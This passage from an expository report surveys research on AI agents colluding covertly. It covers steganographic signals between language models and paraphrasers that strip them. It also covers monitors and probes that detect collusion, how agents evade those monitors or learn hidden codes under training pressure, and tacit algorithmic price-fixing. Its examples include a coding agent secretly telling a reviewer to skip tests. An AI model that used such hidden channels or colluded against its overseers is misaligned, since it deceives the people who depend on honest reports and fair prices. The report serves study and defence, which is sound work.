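Once the game starts, a player can choose its move but not how to express it, because its message depends only on the move, the committed numbers and what has happened so far. The player broadcasts the message with a proof that it is correct, and the proof also has only one valid form. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

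An accomplice who knew the player's private key would learn secrets from the proofs. To prevent this, the players finish the preparations by exchanging sealed physical envelopes, whose contents they need to construct their keys. Nobody may open one until all the envelopes are on the table. If at least one of the other players is honest, an accomplice can't know the finished key.

Lepinski and colleagues proved that some private physical channel like this is necessary, because public broadcasts alone aren't enough for every game. Their method works for any finite game in which everyone can see each player's moves, including ordinary poker. No such protocol can exist for a version of poker in which the other players see how many cards a player exchanges but not which ones.

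The guarantee doesn't cover signals that are part of the game. In one of their examples, a dealer shows player 1 the colours of three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 then guesses the colour of the first card aloud, player 2 the second and player 3 the third. If players 1 and 2 could talk secretly, both could always be right. If they can't, player 1 can still guess correctly every time, but player 2 will be right only half the time. Player 1 could instead use its guess to announce the colour of the second card. Player 2 would then always be right, and player 1 only half the time. A collusion-free protocol still allows this one-bit signal, because removing it would change the game.

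It also doesn't prevent players from planning together beforehand, comparing notes afterwards, or signalling through a cough or the timing of a message.

### Using a mediator instead of envelopes

Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, object that sealed envelopes have no digital equivalent. Even with real envelopes, the organisers would have to control the timing of every delivery, any marks on the paper and perhaps its temperature. They propose sending all messages through a mediator that adds fresh randomness to each one, making any hidden signal unreadable.

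Participants can't collude through the protocol if the mediator is honest. A dishonest mediator could carry messages between them, but it still couldn't read honest bidders' bids or falsify the result. Alwen, shelat and Visconti suggest that the Federal Communications Commission could mediate its own spectrum auctions. It has a strong incentive to prevent collusion, and bidders worried about leaks by its staff wouldn't have to trust it to keep their bids secret.

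Their first protocols covered only two basic cryptographic tasks between two parties. In the later work that describes the Israeli auction, Alwen and colleagues extended the method to any computation by any number of parties. Each participant receives the others' messages only in a sealed digital form, which the mediator creates separately for each recipient.

Participants can also signal by quitting. In the earlier protocols, a participant can send about log₂ *r* bits by choosing which of *r* rounds to quit in, or about 10 bits if there are 1,000 rounds. The later protocol hides who quit and when, so the others learn only whether anyone did. That is still one bit, which was all the two sellers needed, but quitting to send it normally leaves everyone without a result.

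The participants also need a way to check who sent each message. One version of the protocol uses a trusted directory of cryptographic keys, which may let bidders base their strategies on who their rivals are. Another avoids this but needs the mediator to behave honestly while it sets up the keys.

If the hospital used such a protocol for its tender, the cleaning firms' agents couldn't signal to each other through the bidding software. But they could still agree beforehand to quote $120,000. If the hospital published the winning quote every month, the winner could also choose between $119,000 and $120,000 to signal which firm should win next. Both are legitimate quotes, so the protocol would accept either.

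These protocols suit tenders better than open-ended work, because a tender has a limited set of possible moves. An agent that reviews code, for example, has to describe faults in its own words. If any sentence is a legitimate move, the protocol can fix how the agent encrypts its sentence but not which sentence it chooses, and that choice can carry many bits. The restrictor could still have a mediator reword the sentence before delivering it.

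## Paraphrasing messages before delivery

A paraphraser is normally a separate language model that rewords messages, as the wartime censors did. The sender writes as usual, but its text goes only to the paraphraser, and the receiver sees only the reworded version. Because the paraphraser rewords every message, nobody has to work out which ones contain a code.

At the software company whose coding agent hands its work to a reviewing agent, the coding agent might write, "Repaired the login page. The date function could use another look." The paraphraser might deliver, "The login page now works. Please check the date function again." If the agents had agreed that writing "repaired" instead of "fixed" meant "pass this without testing", the reviewing agent would not receive the signal.

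But the coding agent could also signal through its choice of what to mention. Suppose four functions deserve another look, and the agents have agreed that each one stands for a different instruction. If the coding agent mentions only the date function, the paraphraser has no reason to drop the remark, because a reviewer needs to know where to look. The reworded message therefore still conveys the instruction.

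A faithful paraphraser also passes on open proposals to collude. "Let's both quote $120,000" is still an offer to fix prices when reworded. Paraphrasing only helps against hidden signals, so anyone worried about open collusion also needs a monitor or a rule about what agents may discuss.

### How much an ideal paraphraser leaves

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about what a message will mean, as opposed to how the sender will word it. If each possible meaning *m* has probability *p*(*m*), the semantic entropy in bits is

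*H*(*M*) = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*).

Suppose the coding agent has four equally likely things to say and eight equally likely ways to word each of them. The choice of content carries 2 bits and the choice of wording carries 3, so each of the 32 possible messages can carry 5 bits. Perfect paraphrasing removes the 3 bits carried by the wording, leaving the 2 bits of content.

Motwani and colleagues prove a general version of this result: a hidden channel under ideal paraphrasing can carry no more than the semantic entropy. They treat writing a message as two steps, in which the model first picks a meaning and then picks words for it. An ideal paraphraser replaces those words with new ones based only on the meaning. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) adds the condition that the paraphraser never sees the secret the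 sender wants to convey.

Let *W* be the original text, *M* its meaning and *W*′ the text that arrives. Since *W*′ depends on *W* only through *M*,

*I*(*W*; *W*′) ≤ *H*(*M*),

where *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits that one text reveals about the other.

Motwani and colleagues expect real channels to fall short of this limit, partly because the receiver can't always recover the intended meaning. For example, "She has wings" could describe a bird or be a metaphor. Agents that want to avoid suspicion also have to mention things about as often as honest agents would. If an honest agent would mention the date function 70% of the time and each of the other three functions 10% of the time, the semantic entropy falls from 2 bits to about 1.4.

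Even so, 1.4 bits is more than the two sellers in the earlier example needed to settle whose turn it was to win a contract. The limit also applies per message, so agents that exchange many messages can convey much more.

### Rewriting the content as well

A restrictor can reduce semantic entropy by having the paraphraser standardise content too. For example, a reviewer can list three faults in six different orders, so its choice of order can carry about 2.6 bits of hidden information. If the paraphraser always sorts the faults by line number, the reviewer can no longer signal through their order.

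But the reviewer may have put the most serious fault first, and sorting would then remove information the coding agent needs. Motwani and colleagues point out that an agent's order of work may depend on events the paraphraser can't observe. The paraphraser then can't tell whether the order reflects the task or a secret signal. To change content safely, it would need to know nearly as much about the job as the agents do.

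Changing content can also leave the agents with different records of their conversation. For example, the sender may list three faults, but the receiver may get a message that merges two of them. If the sender later refers to "the second fault", the agents may discuss different problems. The restrictor could show the sender what the receiver got, but a colluding sender would then learn which signals survive paraphrasing.

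### How much got through in tests

An early test of paraphrasing concerned a single model hiding its reasoning from human readers. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) wrote programs to hide information in text and recover it, some of which used language models. They made these schemes as strong as they could and measured how much hidden information each defence removed. According to Denamganaï, paraphrasing limited the schemes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

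At that rate, a program would need more than half a million words to leak one of the hospital's 10,000-bit patient records, but a seller could still signal whose turn it was in a short paragraph.

Mathew, Matthews and colleagues studied hidden communication that language models develop on their own in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025). They used two kinds of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. One changed the model's parameters, and the other gave it feedback in its prompt. They then tested two defences: an overseer that read the messages and a paraphraser that rewrote them.

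Mathew and colleagues found that badly specified rewards could lead models to develop unintended hidden communication. Neither defence stopped it completely. Denamganaï reports that in tests on a set of algebra problems, strategies optimised against paraphrasing still conveyed a single hidden bit correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If errors are equally likely in both directions, 90% accuracy amounts to about 0.53 bits per message.

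This result is compatible with the 2023 one, since 3 bits per kilobyte is enough to put one bit into a message of a few hundred characters. The tests also differed in whether the hidden codes could adapt to the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt assumed that a developer would train the paraphraser after fixing the suspect model's parameters, so they did not look for codes that exploited a particular paraphraser's weaknesses. Mathew and colleagues optimised their strategies against paraphrasing. A restrictor should therefore avoid training agents for long periods against a fixed paraphraser, especially if the agents' rewards depend on coordinating.

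Two 2026 papers, *Despite Instructions* and Zhou and May's *Conceptual Steganography*, found that hidden channels can survive paraphrasing or form again under it. Zhou and May, who studied models' written reasoning, also found that a paraphraser designed with the hiding strategy in mind could close much of the channel. This approach is therefore more promising when those restricting communication have some idea of what to look for than when they face an unfamiliar code.

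### Training a paraphraser to reveal the code

A paraphraser can also make a hidden message readable to an overseer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to do this by narrowing the "steganographic gap", which is how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than an overseer who doesn't.

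The experiment used a simple task in which a model tracks a coin through a series of flips and then says which side is up. One model was trained to reason in codewords instead of writing "heads" and "tails". The same model wrote the reasoning and read it back, so it was effectively sending messages to itself. The overseer was another model, trained on the same task without codewords.

Reading the coded reasoning raised the first model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same text raised the overseer's accuracy by only about 4 points, 92% less.

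Anwar and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a paraphraser based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They rewarded it for narrowing the gap and penalised it if its rewriting changed the first model's answer. Without the penalty, the paraphraser could have narrowed the gap just by making the text useless to everyone. For comparison, they trained a second paraphraser to preserve answers and do well on the task, with no reward for narrowing the gap.

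Only the paraphraser trained on the gap made the text much more useful to the overseer. It nearly eliminated the gap while leaving the reasoning about as useful to the model that wrote it.

This paraphraser states hidden content openly instead of removing it. If it had successfully rewritten the coding agent's signal, the overseer would have seen the instruction to pass the code without testing, but so would the reviewer. The company would therefore need to check each rewritten message before delivering it, or be able to undo whatever the reviewer did in response. This method is most useful when the task also requires the hidden content, as it did with the coin, because removing that content would lower performance.

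The method may be hard to use against an unknown code. Anwar and colleagues had a model that could already read the codewords, and they could compare it with the overseer on a task with right answers. Someone who only suspects two agents of collusion may not know what decision their messages are meant to influence. The result is promising, but the experiment used one small vocabulary of codewords in one artificial task, so it is not evidence that the paraphraser would expose collusion in a market.

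### What paraphrasing does to the work

Paraphrasing can also make agents worse at their jobs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a test with ChatDev, a system in which language-model agents work together to develop software. The agents tried to write four small programs, including a maze generator and the puzzle game 2048. They made ten attempts at each program without paraphrasing, ten with a paraphraser that had no context, and ten with one that had context about the task. Adding up the results for all four programs gives these totals:

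| Result | No paraphrasing | Paraphraser without context | Paraphraser with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Partial success | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Failure | 13 | 20 | 23 |

Paraphrasing reduced the success rate from 38% to 10% when the paraphraser had no context about the task, and to 8% when it did. There is no sign here that context made paraphrasing less damaging. Much of the drop came from one program, Painter, which succeeded seven times without paraphrasing, never with the paraphraser that lacked context, and once with the other.

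*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* concludes that simple paraphrasing does not offer an acceptable trade-off between security and performance in realistic settings, and that some covert channels remained despite the loss of performance. The totals do suggest that paraphrasing reduces performance, but four small programs are a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion. The test dates from 2024, and newer models may rewrite technical messages more accurately. Software is also an unusually demanding case, because changing one file name can break a program.

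Other work depends on exact wording too. If a firm quotes $118,764, the hospital can't accept a paraphrase that says "about $119,000". If a contract requires cleaners to disinfect a ward "before" each shift, changing this to "around the start of" each shift changes what they have agreed to do. The restrictor can tell the paraphraser to leave prices, names, code and contract terms alone, but agents can then use those parts to signal. It is often better to put them in a fixed form and paraphrase only the remaining free text.

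Paraphrasing also takes time because every message has to pass through another system. Motwani and colleagues list this delay among its drawbacks. If each rewrite takes three seconds, a job with 200 messages, sent one after another, takes ten minutes longer. That would matter little in a monthly tender, but even three seconds would be too long for agents that trade within fractions of a second.

### Choosing a paraphraser

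The paraphraser sees every message and can change any of them, so the restrictor has to trust it to protect confidential information and preserve the facts. It could omit a warning by accident, or add a signal of its own if it is colluding with the agents. Anwar and colleagues point out that a paraphraser may remove legitimate steps from a model's reasoning. If the restrictor keeps the original and rewritten versions of each message, someone can later check for such changes.

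Roger and Greenblatt argue that the paraphraser has to be too weak to read information hidden in a message and keep it in the rewritten text. A stronger model might preserve the hidden information without intending to collude, because it treats that information as part of what the text means. But a weak model is more likely to misunderstand a technical message and alter a fact.

Using a copy of one of the agents as the paraphraser is especially risky, because copies may settle on the same code without discussing it. Motwani and colleagues asked models to name a coding scheme that a copy of themselves would also choose. GPT-4, released in 2023, agreed with its copy 56% of the time, while the older and smaller models they tested agreed at most 12% of the time. Agreeing on the name of a scheme is much easier than using it unnoticed, but the result suggests that a paraphraser should come from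 a different model family than the agents.

An overseer may be better at reading agents' hidden messages if it is related to the agents. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and found that overseers based on GPT-4.1 could use more of the hidden information than overseers based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that related models may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, or that GPT-5's stricter guardrails may have limited its performance. If the first explanation is right, a restrictor should use an unrelated model to paraphrase messages and destroy a code, but might do better with a related model when trying to read it.

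## Monitoring messages and behaviour

A monitor tries to identify colluding agents and, unlike a paraphraser, does not alter the messages. Depending on its access, it may read messages, compare how different agents respond to them, measure the agents' behaviour, or examine the models' internals.

### The limits of reading messages

A monitor that only reads messages works only if colluding agents write differently from honest ones. Suppose honest coding agents write "fixed" in half of their reports and "repaired" in the other half, for no particular reason. A colluding agent writes "repaired" when it wants the reviewer to skip the tests, which also happens half the time. A monitor that flags "repaired" will flag half of the colluding agent's reports and half of the honest agents' reports.

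Let *P*(*z*) be the probability that an honest agent sends message *z*, and *Q*(*z*) the probability that a colluding agent sends it. If a monitor flags a share *c* of colluding messages and a share *f* of honest ones, then

*c* − *f* ≤ ½ Σ |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|.

If the two distributions are identical, the right-hand side is zero, and the monitor can't flag colluding messages at a higher rate than honest ones.

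Researchers often score monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a random colluding case as more suspicious than a random innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Using Christian Cachin's 1998 measure of security, Denamganaï shows that the AUROC of a monitor that reads messages is at most ½ + √(*ε*/2). Here *ε* is the relative entropy between the distributions of innocent and colluding messages, which measures how much they differ. If *ε* is 0.02, the monitor's AUROC is at most 0.6.

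In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn used a weaker standard, under which the distributions may differ as long as no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. Later researchers showed that language models can meet Cachin's stricter standard if the sender and receiver share a secret key.

These results assume that the monitor sees only the messages and doesn't know the colluders' key or convention. They also assume that the colluders can imitate honest messages across the whole conversation. For example, suppose honest agents choose between "fixed" and "repaired" independently each time, while a colluder always uses the same word twice in a row. Each of the colluder's messages looks ordinary, but a monitor can detect the pattern by looking at the messages in pairs.

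Small differences between covert and ordinary messages can also become easier to detect across many messages. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model that passed on routing instructions while covertly revealing one private fact per message. A monitor that knew how the sender worked had an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on batches of 16. Monitors without that knowledge did no better than chance. When the sender kept its messages close to the distribution of ordinary messages, even the informed monitor had an AUROC of only 0.54.

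Pandey and colleagues also prove that watching the receiver doesn't help if the receiver acts only on the message. The monitor lacks a trusted record of what information the sender had when it wrote each message. The software company could build such a record by testing the code itself, and might find that "repaired" always accompanies faulty code. The hospital can't do this because it never sees the cleaning firms' private data. The same experiments support using fixed forms instead. Reducing each message to a standard form of the route left every decision unchanged and limited the leak to at most 0.028 bits.

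Colluders may also evade message monitors by saying nothing suspicious. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that debated for four rounds and then voted, with some members secretly instructed to push the option that the evidence didn't support. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for that option before the vote. The best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from public positions caught 5% of attempts when allowed false alarms in 1% of innocent cases.

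### Comparing two readers

A message that looks ordinary may still help its intended receiver more than it helps anyone else. The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues measures that advantage. An auditor chooses a task with known answers and gives it to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability, called the sentinel. Each attempts the task with and without the message. If *U* is a model's score, the information it can use from the message is

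*I* = *U*(with the message) − *U*(without it),

and the steganographic gap is *I* for the receiver minus *I* for the sentinel. In the earlier coin-flip experiment, the gap was 48 percentage points.

The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not on how much of it there is. If the task were to predict the next winner, a one-bit hidden message to one seller indicating whose turn it is would produce a large gap, while a page of hidden trivia would produce almost none.

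The auditor therefore has to choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some models' reasoning with a simple cipher that left numbers unchanged. The gap was almost zero when the task was to answer the original question, because the numbers were enough to answer it. When the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being evaluated, the gap grew sharply as they enciphered more of the words. Similarly, an auditor who asked which ward the cleaning firms' messages were about would miss a code for which firm should win.

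A signal that everyone can read produces no gap, even if it is harmful. In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications warmly for Welsh applicants and coldly for English ones, and then to approve or reject the applications based on those summaries. An untrained model could predict the right decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained one, at 88%. A test for secrecy would therefore miss this bias, though an ordinary message reader might notice it.

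The method requires the auditor to intercept messages, replay them to both models and test the responses safely. It misses a receiver that acts on a message only after the test has ended. The auditor also has to decide how large a gap justifies an alarm, and can raise a false alarm or miss a hidden code. A sentinel too weak to follow the text produces a false alarm. A hidden code is more likely if the gap persists with sentinels that are stronger or have more time to reason. A receiver can also hide the gap by deliberately doing badly, but to be convincing it would have to match the sentinel's performance. Anwar and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

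### Putting an outsider in the partner's seat

Denamganaï proposed Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi), which doesn't need a test question. It assumes that a code carried by wording matters only to an agent that knows the code. The auditor takes a prompt from the suspected partner's logs and has the partner's model answer it several times, first with the original message and then with a paraphrase. An outsider then answers both versions. The outsider is a fresh copy of the same model, with the same role and public history but none of the partner's private instructions or notes.

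For each agent, the auditor measures how much the paraphrase changes its actions:

change = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *p*′(*a*)|,

where *p*(*a*) is how often the agent takes action *a* after the original message and *p*′(*a*) how often it does so after the paraphrase. Suppose the partner holds its price in all five replies to the original but lowers it in four of five replies to the paraphrase. Its change is 0.8. If the outsider's change is 0, PoPLi is 0.8. The auditor also subtracts the variation to be expected from randomness alone.

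Denamganaï tested this in a smaller version of the double auction that Agrawal and colleagues used, with three buyers and three sellers trading for ten hours. One seller's messages followed a script. In some markets, the first letter of each scripted message signalled to a second seller whether to hold or lower its price. Denamganaï ran ten markets for each of five conditions. Two message readers, both based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, also looked for collusion. One saw only the scripted seller's messages, and the other saw every seller's.

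| Condition | PoPLi, with 95% interval | Markets flagged from one seller's messages | Markets flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arranged collusion | −0.02 [−0.09, 0.04] | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 [−0.13, 0.10] | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 [−0.22, 0.00] | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 [0.41, 0.75] | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
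| Joint reward, code and stated intention | 0.48 [0.32, 0.64] when they agreed; 0.53 [0.30, 0.74] when they conflicted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

PoPLi was high in every condition with a code and close to zero in the others. The outsider responded when the scripted seller openly stated its intention, so it wasn't ignoring the messages. Neither message reader could tell the conditions apart. The nine alarms in markets without arranged collusion may not be mistakes, however, because the unscripted sellers had talked openly about price floors.

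Each PoPLi score pools 40 trading hours from ten markets, so the experiment doesn't show how often the test would be wrong about a single market. The code was unusually easy to detect, since the experimenters supplied it and any good paraphrase was likely to destroy it. The test can't detect codes carried by meaning, such as the coding agent's choice of which function to mention. It also missed the pair that colluded through a joint reward without a code. If copies of a model share a convention from their training, the outsider may know the code too, which would lower the score. The auditor also needs the agents' logged prompts. A platform that hosts the agents would have them, but the hospital would have to get them from the firms.

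### Measuring what agents do

*Colosseum*, the auditing framework mentioned earlier, compares what a team of agents achieves with what it could have achieved. It works on tasks where the auditor can calculate a joint score *F* for any combination of the agents' actions. Regret is the score the team loses:

regret = *F*(best actions) − *F*(actual actions).

If the best way to divide a software company's tasks is worth 100 points and the agents choose a division worth 85, their regret is 15.

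The comparison with the same team without a secret channel matters because agents can also lose points through incompetence. *Colosseum* also measures who bears the loss. An agent's individual regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If the suspects could each have earned 2 more points and the others 6 more, the advantage is 4.

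When two agents had a secret channel but no instruction to collude, their advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence of collusion, because random variation would raise the advantage in about half the models even if the channel made no difference. A language model also rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and its rating rose by at least one point for only two models. When the agents were told to maximise their combined reward, each measure rose in 15 models. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then chose harmless actions, so an auditor who read only the messages would have overestimated the damage.

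*Colosseum* also tested two remedies. In the first, a monitor read the secret channel and posted any private deals on a public board visible to all the agents. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, the coalition's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. The 95% interval for the reduction was wide, from 0.7 to 6.1. The monitor had full access to the channel, and the test did not show how often it would expose innocent coordination.

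The other remedy dealt with lies. Colluding agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable for meetings. The other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases when they could not check it, and in none when they could see a tamper-proof record of the colleague's calendar, although the colluders kept repeating it. This remedy works without anyone identifying the colluders, but only for claims that someone can check against a reliable record.

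To measure a coalition's advantage, the auditor has to know which agents belong to it and what the best outcome would be worth. The software company may be able to estimate that value, because its agents are supposed to share one goal. The cleaning firms are supposed to compete, so an auditor of their tender would look for suspicious patterns in the bids instead.

### Looking inside the models

While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some recent systems let agents send each other these activations directly, which is called latent communication. This can be several times faster than exchanging text, but the transcript then shows the agents' actions without their messages to each other.

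*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for such exchanges in simulated auctions where some bidders tried to keep prices low. The monitor first learned what ordinary exchanges looked like. It then checked whether a new exchange was unusual, whether the exchange made the receiver bid lower than in a matching run without the suspect signal, and whether it activated unfamiliar features of the model.

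The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when the sender and receiver used the same model and 0.854 when they used different models, whose internal states Kaur and colleagues first had to translate. Both figures include cases where the bidders colluded in open text, so less is known about detecting latent signals alone than these figures suggest.

In a separate test with 25 to 100 bidders, all using one small model, the monitor scored from 0.917 to 1 on latent collusion, the only kind counted. Comparing bids with the matching runs was enough for a perfect score at every size, while checking whether the exchange looked unusual scored only 0.5 to 0.667. The monitor therefore depends heavily on rerunning the same decision without the suspect signal. Kaur and colleagues also prepared the signal in advance and told the receivers to expect one, so the test doesn't show whether agents would invent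 such signals themselves.

Activations can also help reveal collusion when agents communicate in text. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in activations. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions and combined the results across agents. They tested the probes on a card game in which colluding players secretly signalled the count. The best method for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1. A Claude Sonnet model given the transcripts and examples from the probes' training data caught 11 of 20 colluding groups. The probes were less reliable when nobody had instructed the agents to collude.

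Mohsin and Rahman point out that in such tests, every colluder has an instruction to collude and no honest agent does, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the instruction and refused it, and found that a probe built using the published method couldn't tell them from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their own probe could (AUROC 1), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

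They then gave agents the same instruction and let each decide whether to follow it. A probe trained on these decisions scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so activations seem to contain some information about what an agent has decided. As a monitor, the probe caught 45% of attempts, with false alarms in 1% of innocent cases. That is far more than the 5% the message reader caught, but well short of the nearly perfect scores in earlier tests.

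All of these methods need access to the models' internals. The company that runs the agents may have this, but a hospital dealing with two outside firms usually won't.

### False alarms and deterrence

If collusion is rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose agents rig 100 of 10,000 tenders, and a monitor performs as well as that last probe. It catches 45 rigged tenders and wrongly flags 99 honest ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. If agents rig only ten tenders, the share of correct alarms falls to about 4%. An alarm is therefore better used as a reason to investigate than as proof of guilt.

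False alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose every alarm leads to a fine *F*. A firm whose agent colludes gains *G* but pays the fine with probability *c*, while an honest firm pays it with probability *f*. Collusion is unprofitable only if

(*c* − *f*)*F* > *G*.

Each cleaning firm gains about $20,000 per tender by colluding. If *c* is 45% and *f* is 1%, a fine of about $45,500 is enough to deter collusion and costs an honest firm an average of $455 per tender. If *c* is only 5%, as it was for the message reader, the fine has to exceed $500,000, and honest firms lose an average of $5,000 per tender. If hidden messages are indistinguishable from ordinary ones, a message reader's *c* equals its *f*, and no fine based on its alarms can deter collusion. The detection rates come from simulated committees, so the amounts are only illustrative.

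Fining a firm gives it a reason to restrain its agent, but the agent may not take the fine into account unless its instructions or training make it do so. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, sellers under pressure from their CEO charged almost the same prices whether or not they knew that an overseer was reading their messages. Rose and colleagues cite research by Syrnikov and colleagues, who found that a ban alone did not prevent collusion when agents were under pressure to optimise their results.

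Announcing a monitor can make it less effective. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment in which Das and colleagues warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The probe still ranked the agents by suspicion almost as well as before, but it caught fewer colluders because their scores had fallen below its fixed alarm level. Anyone who announces a probe should therefore reset its alarm level using agents given the same warning. It also makes sense to disclose the monitoring but not exactly how it works.

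### Training against a monitor

Using a monitor's alarms to train agents not to collude can teach them to hide collusion better, because the training rewards any behaviour that avoids an alarm. Suppose an agent earns 15 points by acting honestly and 20 by colluding, and loses 20 whenever the monitor flags it. If the monitor catches open collusion 90% of the time and hidden collusion 5% of the time, open collusion earns an average of 2 points and hidden collusion 19. Honest behaviour earns more than open collusion, but if the agent ever finds a way to hide its collusion, training will favour hidden collusion over honesty.

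Mathew and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that hidden communication can emerge when models train under an overseer. Rose and colleagues cite related research in which monitoring a model's written reasoning became less reliable after training put pressure on that reasoning.

A restrictor can reduce this risk by using alarms to decide which agents to investigate and keeping those alarms out of the agents' rewards. If it trains against one monitor, it can keep another out of training to check whether collusion has stopped or only become harder to see. But if a company repeatedly replaces the agents that a monitor flags and keeps the rest, it may end up with agents that are good at avoiding that monitor, even without training against it.

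## Coordination that needs no messages

Even if the hospital blocks every message between the two cleaning firms' agents, the agents can still take turns winning the contract. One quotes $120,000 in odd months and the other does so in even months, and the agent whose turn it isn't quotes more than the hospital will pay. Each agent only needs to know the date, so they don't have to signal each other.

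Strict turns are also slightly easier to sustain than the random turns that two sellers could arrange with one bit. An agent that undercuts out of turn gains just under $40,000, then earns nothing if the other competes from then on. If it waits, it earns $40,000 next month and every second month after that. With a discount factor of *d*, waiting is worth

$40,000 × (*d* + *d*³ + *d*⁵ + …) = $40,000 × *d* / (1 − *d*²).

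Waiting is at least as profitable as undercutting if *d* + *d*² ≥ 1, which means *d* must be at least about 0.62. When turns were random, *d* had to be at least 2/3, because an agent's next turn might not come for a long time.

Coordination without messages is hard to start. If neither agent can propose a plan, each has to guess whether the other would accept it, and they have to settle who goes first. People and programs sometimes manage this in experiments, mostly when there are few competitors.

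### Bidding in silence

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, studied 120 markets in which students could communicate only by bidding. The same two or five students met for up to 25 auctions, each for two objects, A and B. Each object had a random value between 1 and 100 for each student. Bidding on both objects was open, started at 1, and ended when nobody wanted to raise either price.

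Suppose A is worth 38 to the first bidder and 36 to the second, while B is worth 8 to the first and 29 to the second. If they compete, the first wins A for 36, the second wins B for 8, and the seller receives 44. If they are willing to divide the objects, both start by bidding on A. Once A's price reaches 8, the second bidder could earn at most 27 by bidding 9, but 28 by taking B for 1, so it switches to B. The first bidder doesn't bid on B, because that would restart the contest for A. The seller receives 8 for A and 1 for B, a total of 9.

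Kwasnica and Sherstyuk counted a market as collusive if its average price was less than half the competitive level. Three of the 30 pairs who were new to the experiment colluded, compared with 10 of the 18 pairs who had taken part before. None of the five-bidder markets was collusive.

In some markets, a student who won both objects also received a bonus, which was lost if the pair split the objects. Colluding pairs often took turns buying both at the minimum price instead. Five of 16 new pairs colluded when the bonus was 50, but none of 16 did when it was 101. Sealed bids would have prevented the switch from A to B partway through an auction, but the students could still have taken turns from one auction to the next.

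### Programs that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices against one another. Each program treats the previous round's prices as the current state, *s*, and picks a price, *p*. It then updates *Q*(*s*, *p*), its estimate of what that price is worth in that state:

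new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* × [profit + *d* × best *Q* in the next state].

The number *α* sets how quickly new results replace old ones. Because the last term counts future profit, a program can learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to a state where rivals charge less.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices.

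It is less clear how often this would happen outside a simulation. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) points out that such programs need long and costly training, and that competitors can easily exploit them. Other learning methods also behave differently. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven of them in pairs, in a market where every customer buys from the cheaper seller. After ten million rounds, prices were close to the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. In one of the other three, a method paired with itself kept prices near the maximum.

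The German petrol stations mentioned earlier provide evidence from outside the laboratory. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted them. This suggests that the gain came from how the algorithms responded to one another, and not just from each station setting better prices.

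### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without this kind of training. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents could interact only through the prices they set.

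Nobody told the agents how demand worked. If the two firms charged *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1 sold

*q*₁ = 100*A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1), where *A*₁ = exp[(2 − *p*₁)/0.25] and *A*₂ = exp[(2 − *p*₂)/0.25].

Each unit costs the firm 1. If each firm does the best it can against the other's price, both charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 per round. They earn the most together, about 34 each, when both charge 1.93. But a firm whose rival charges 1.93 could cut its price to 1.66 and earn about 41 that round, so the firms face a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

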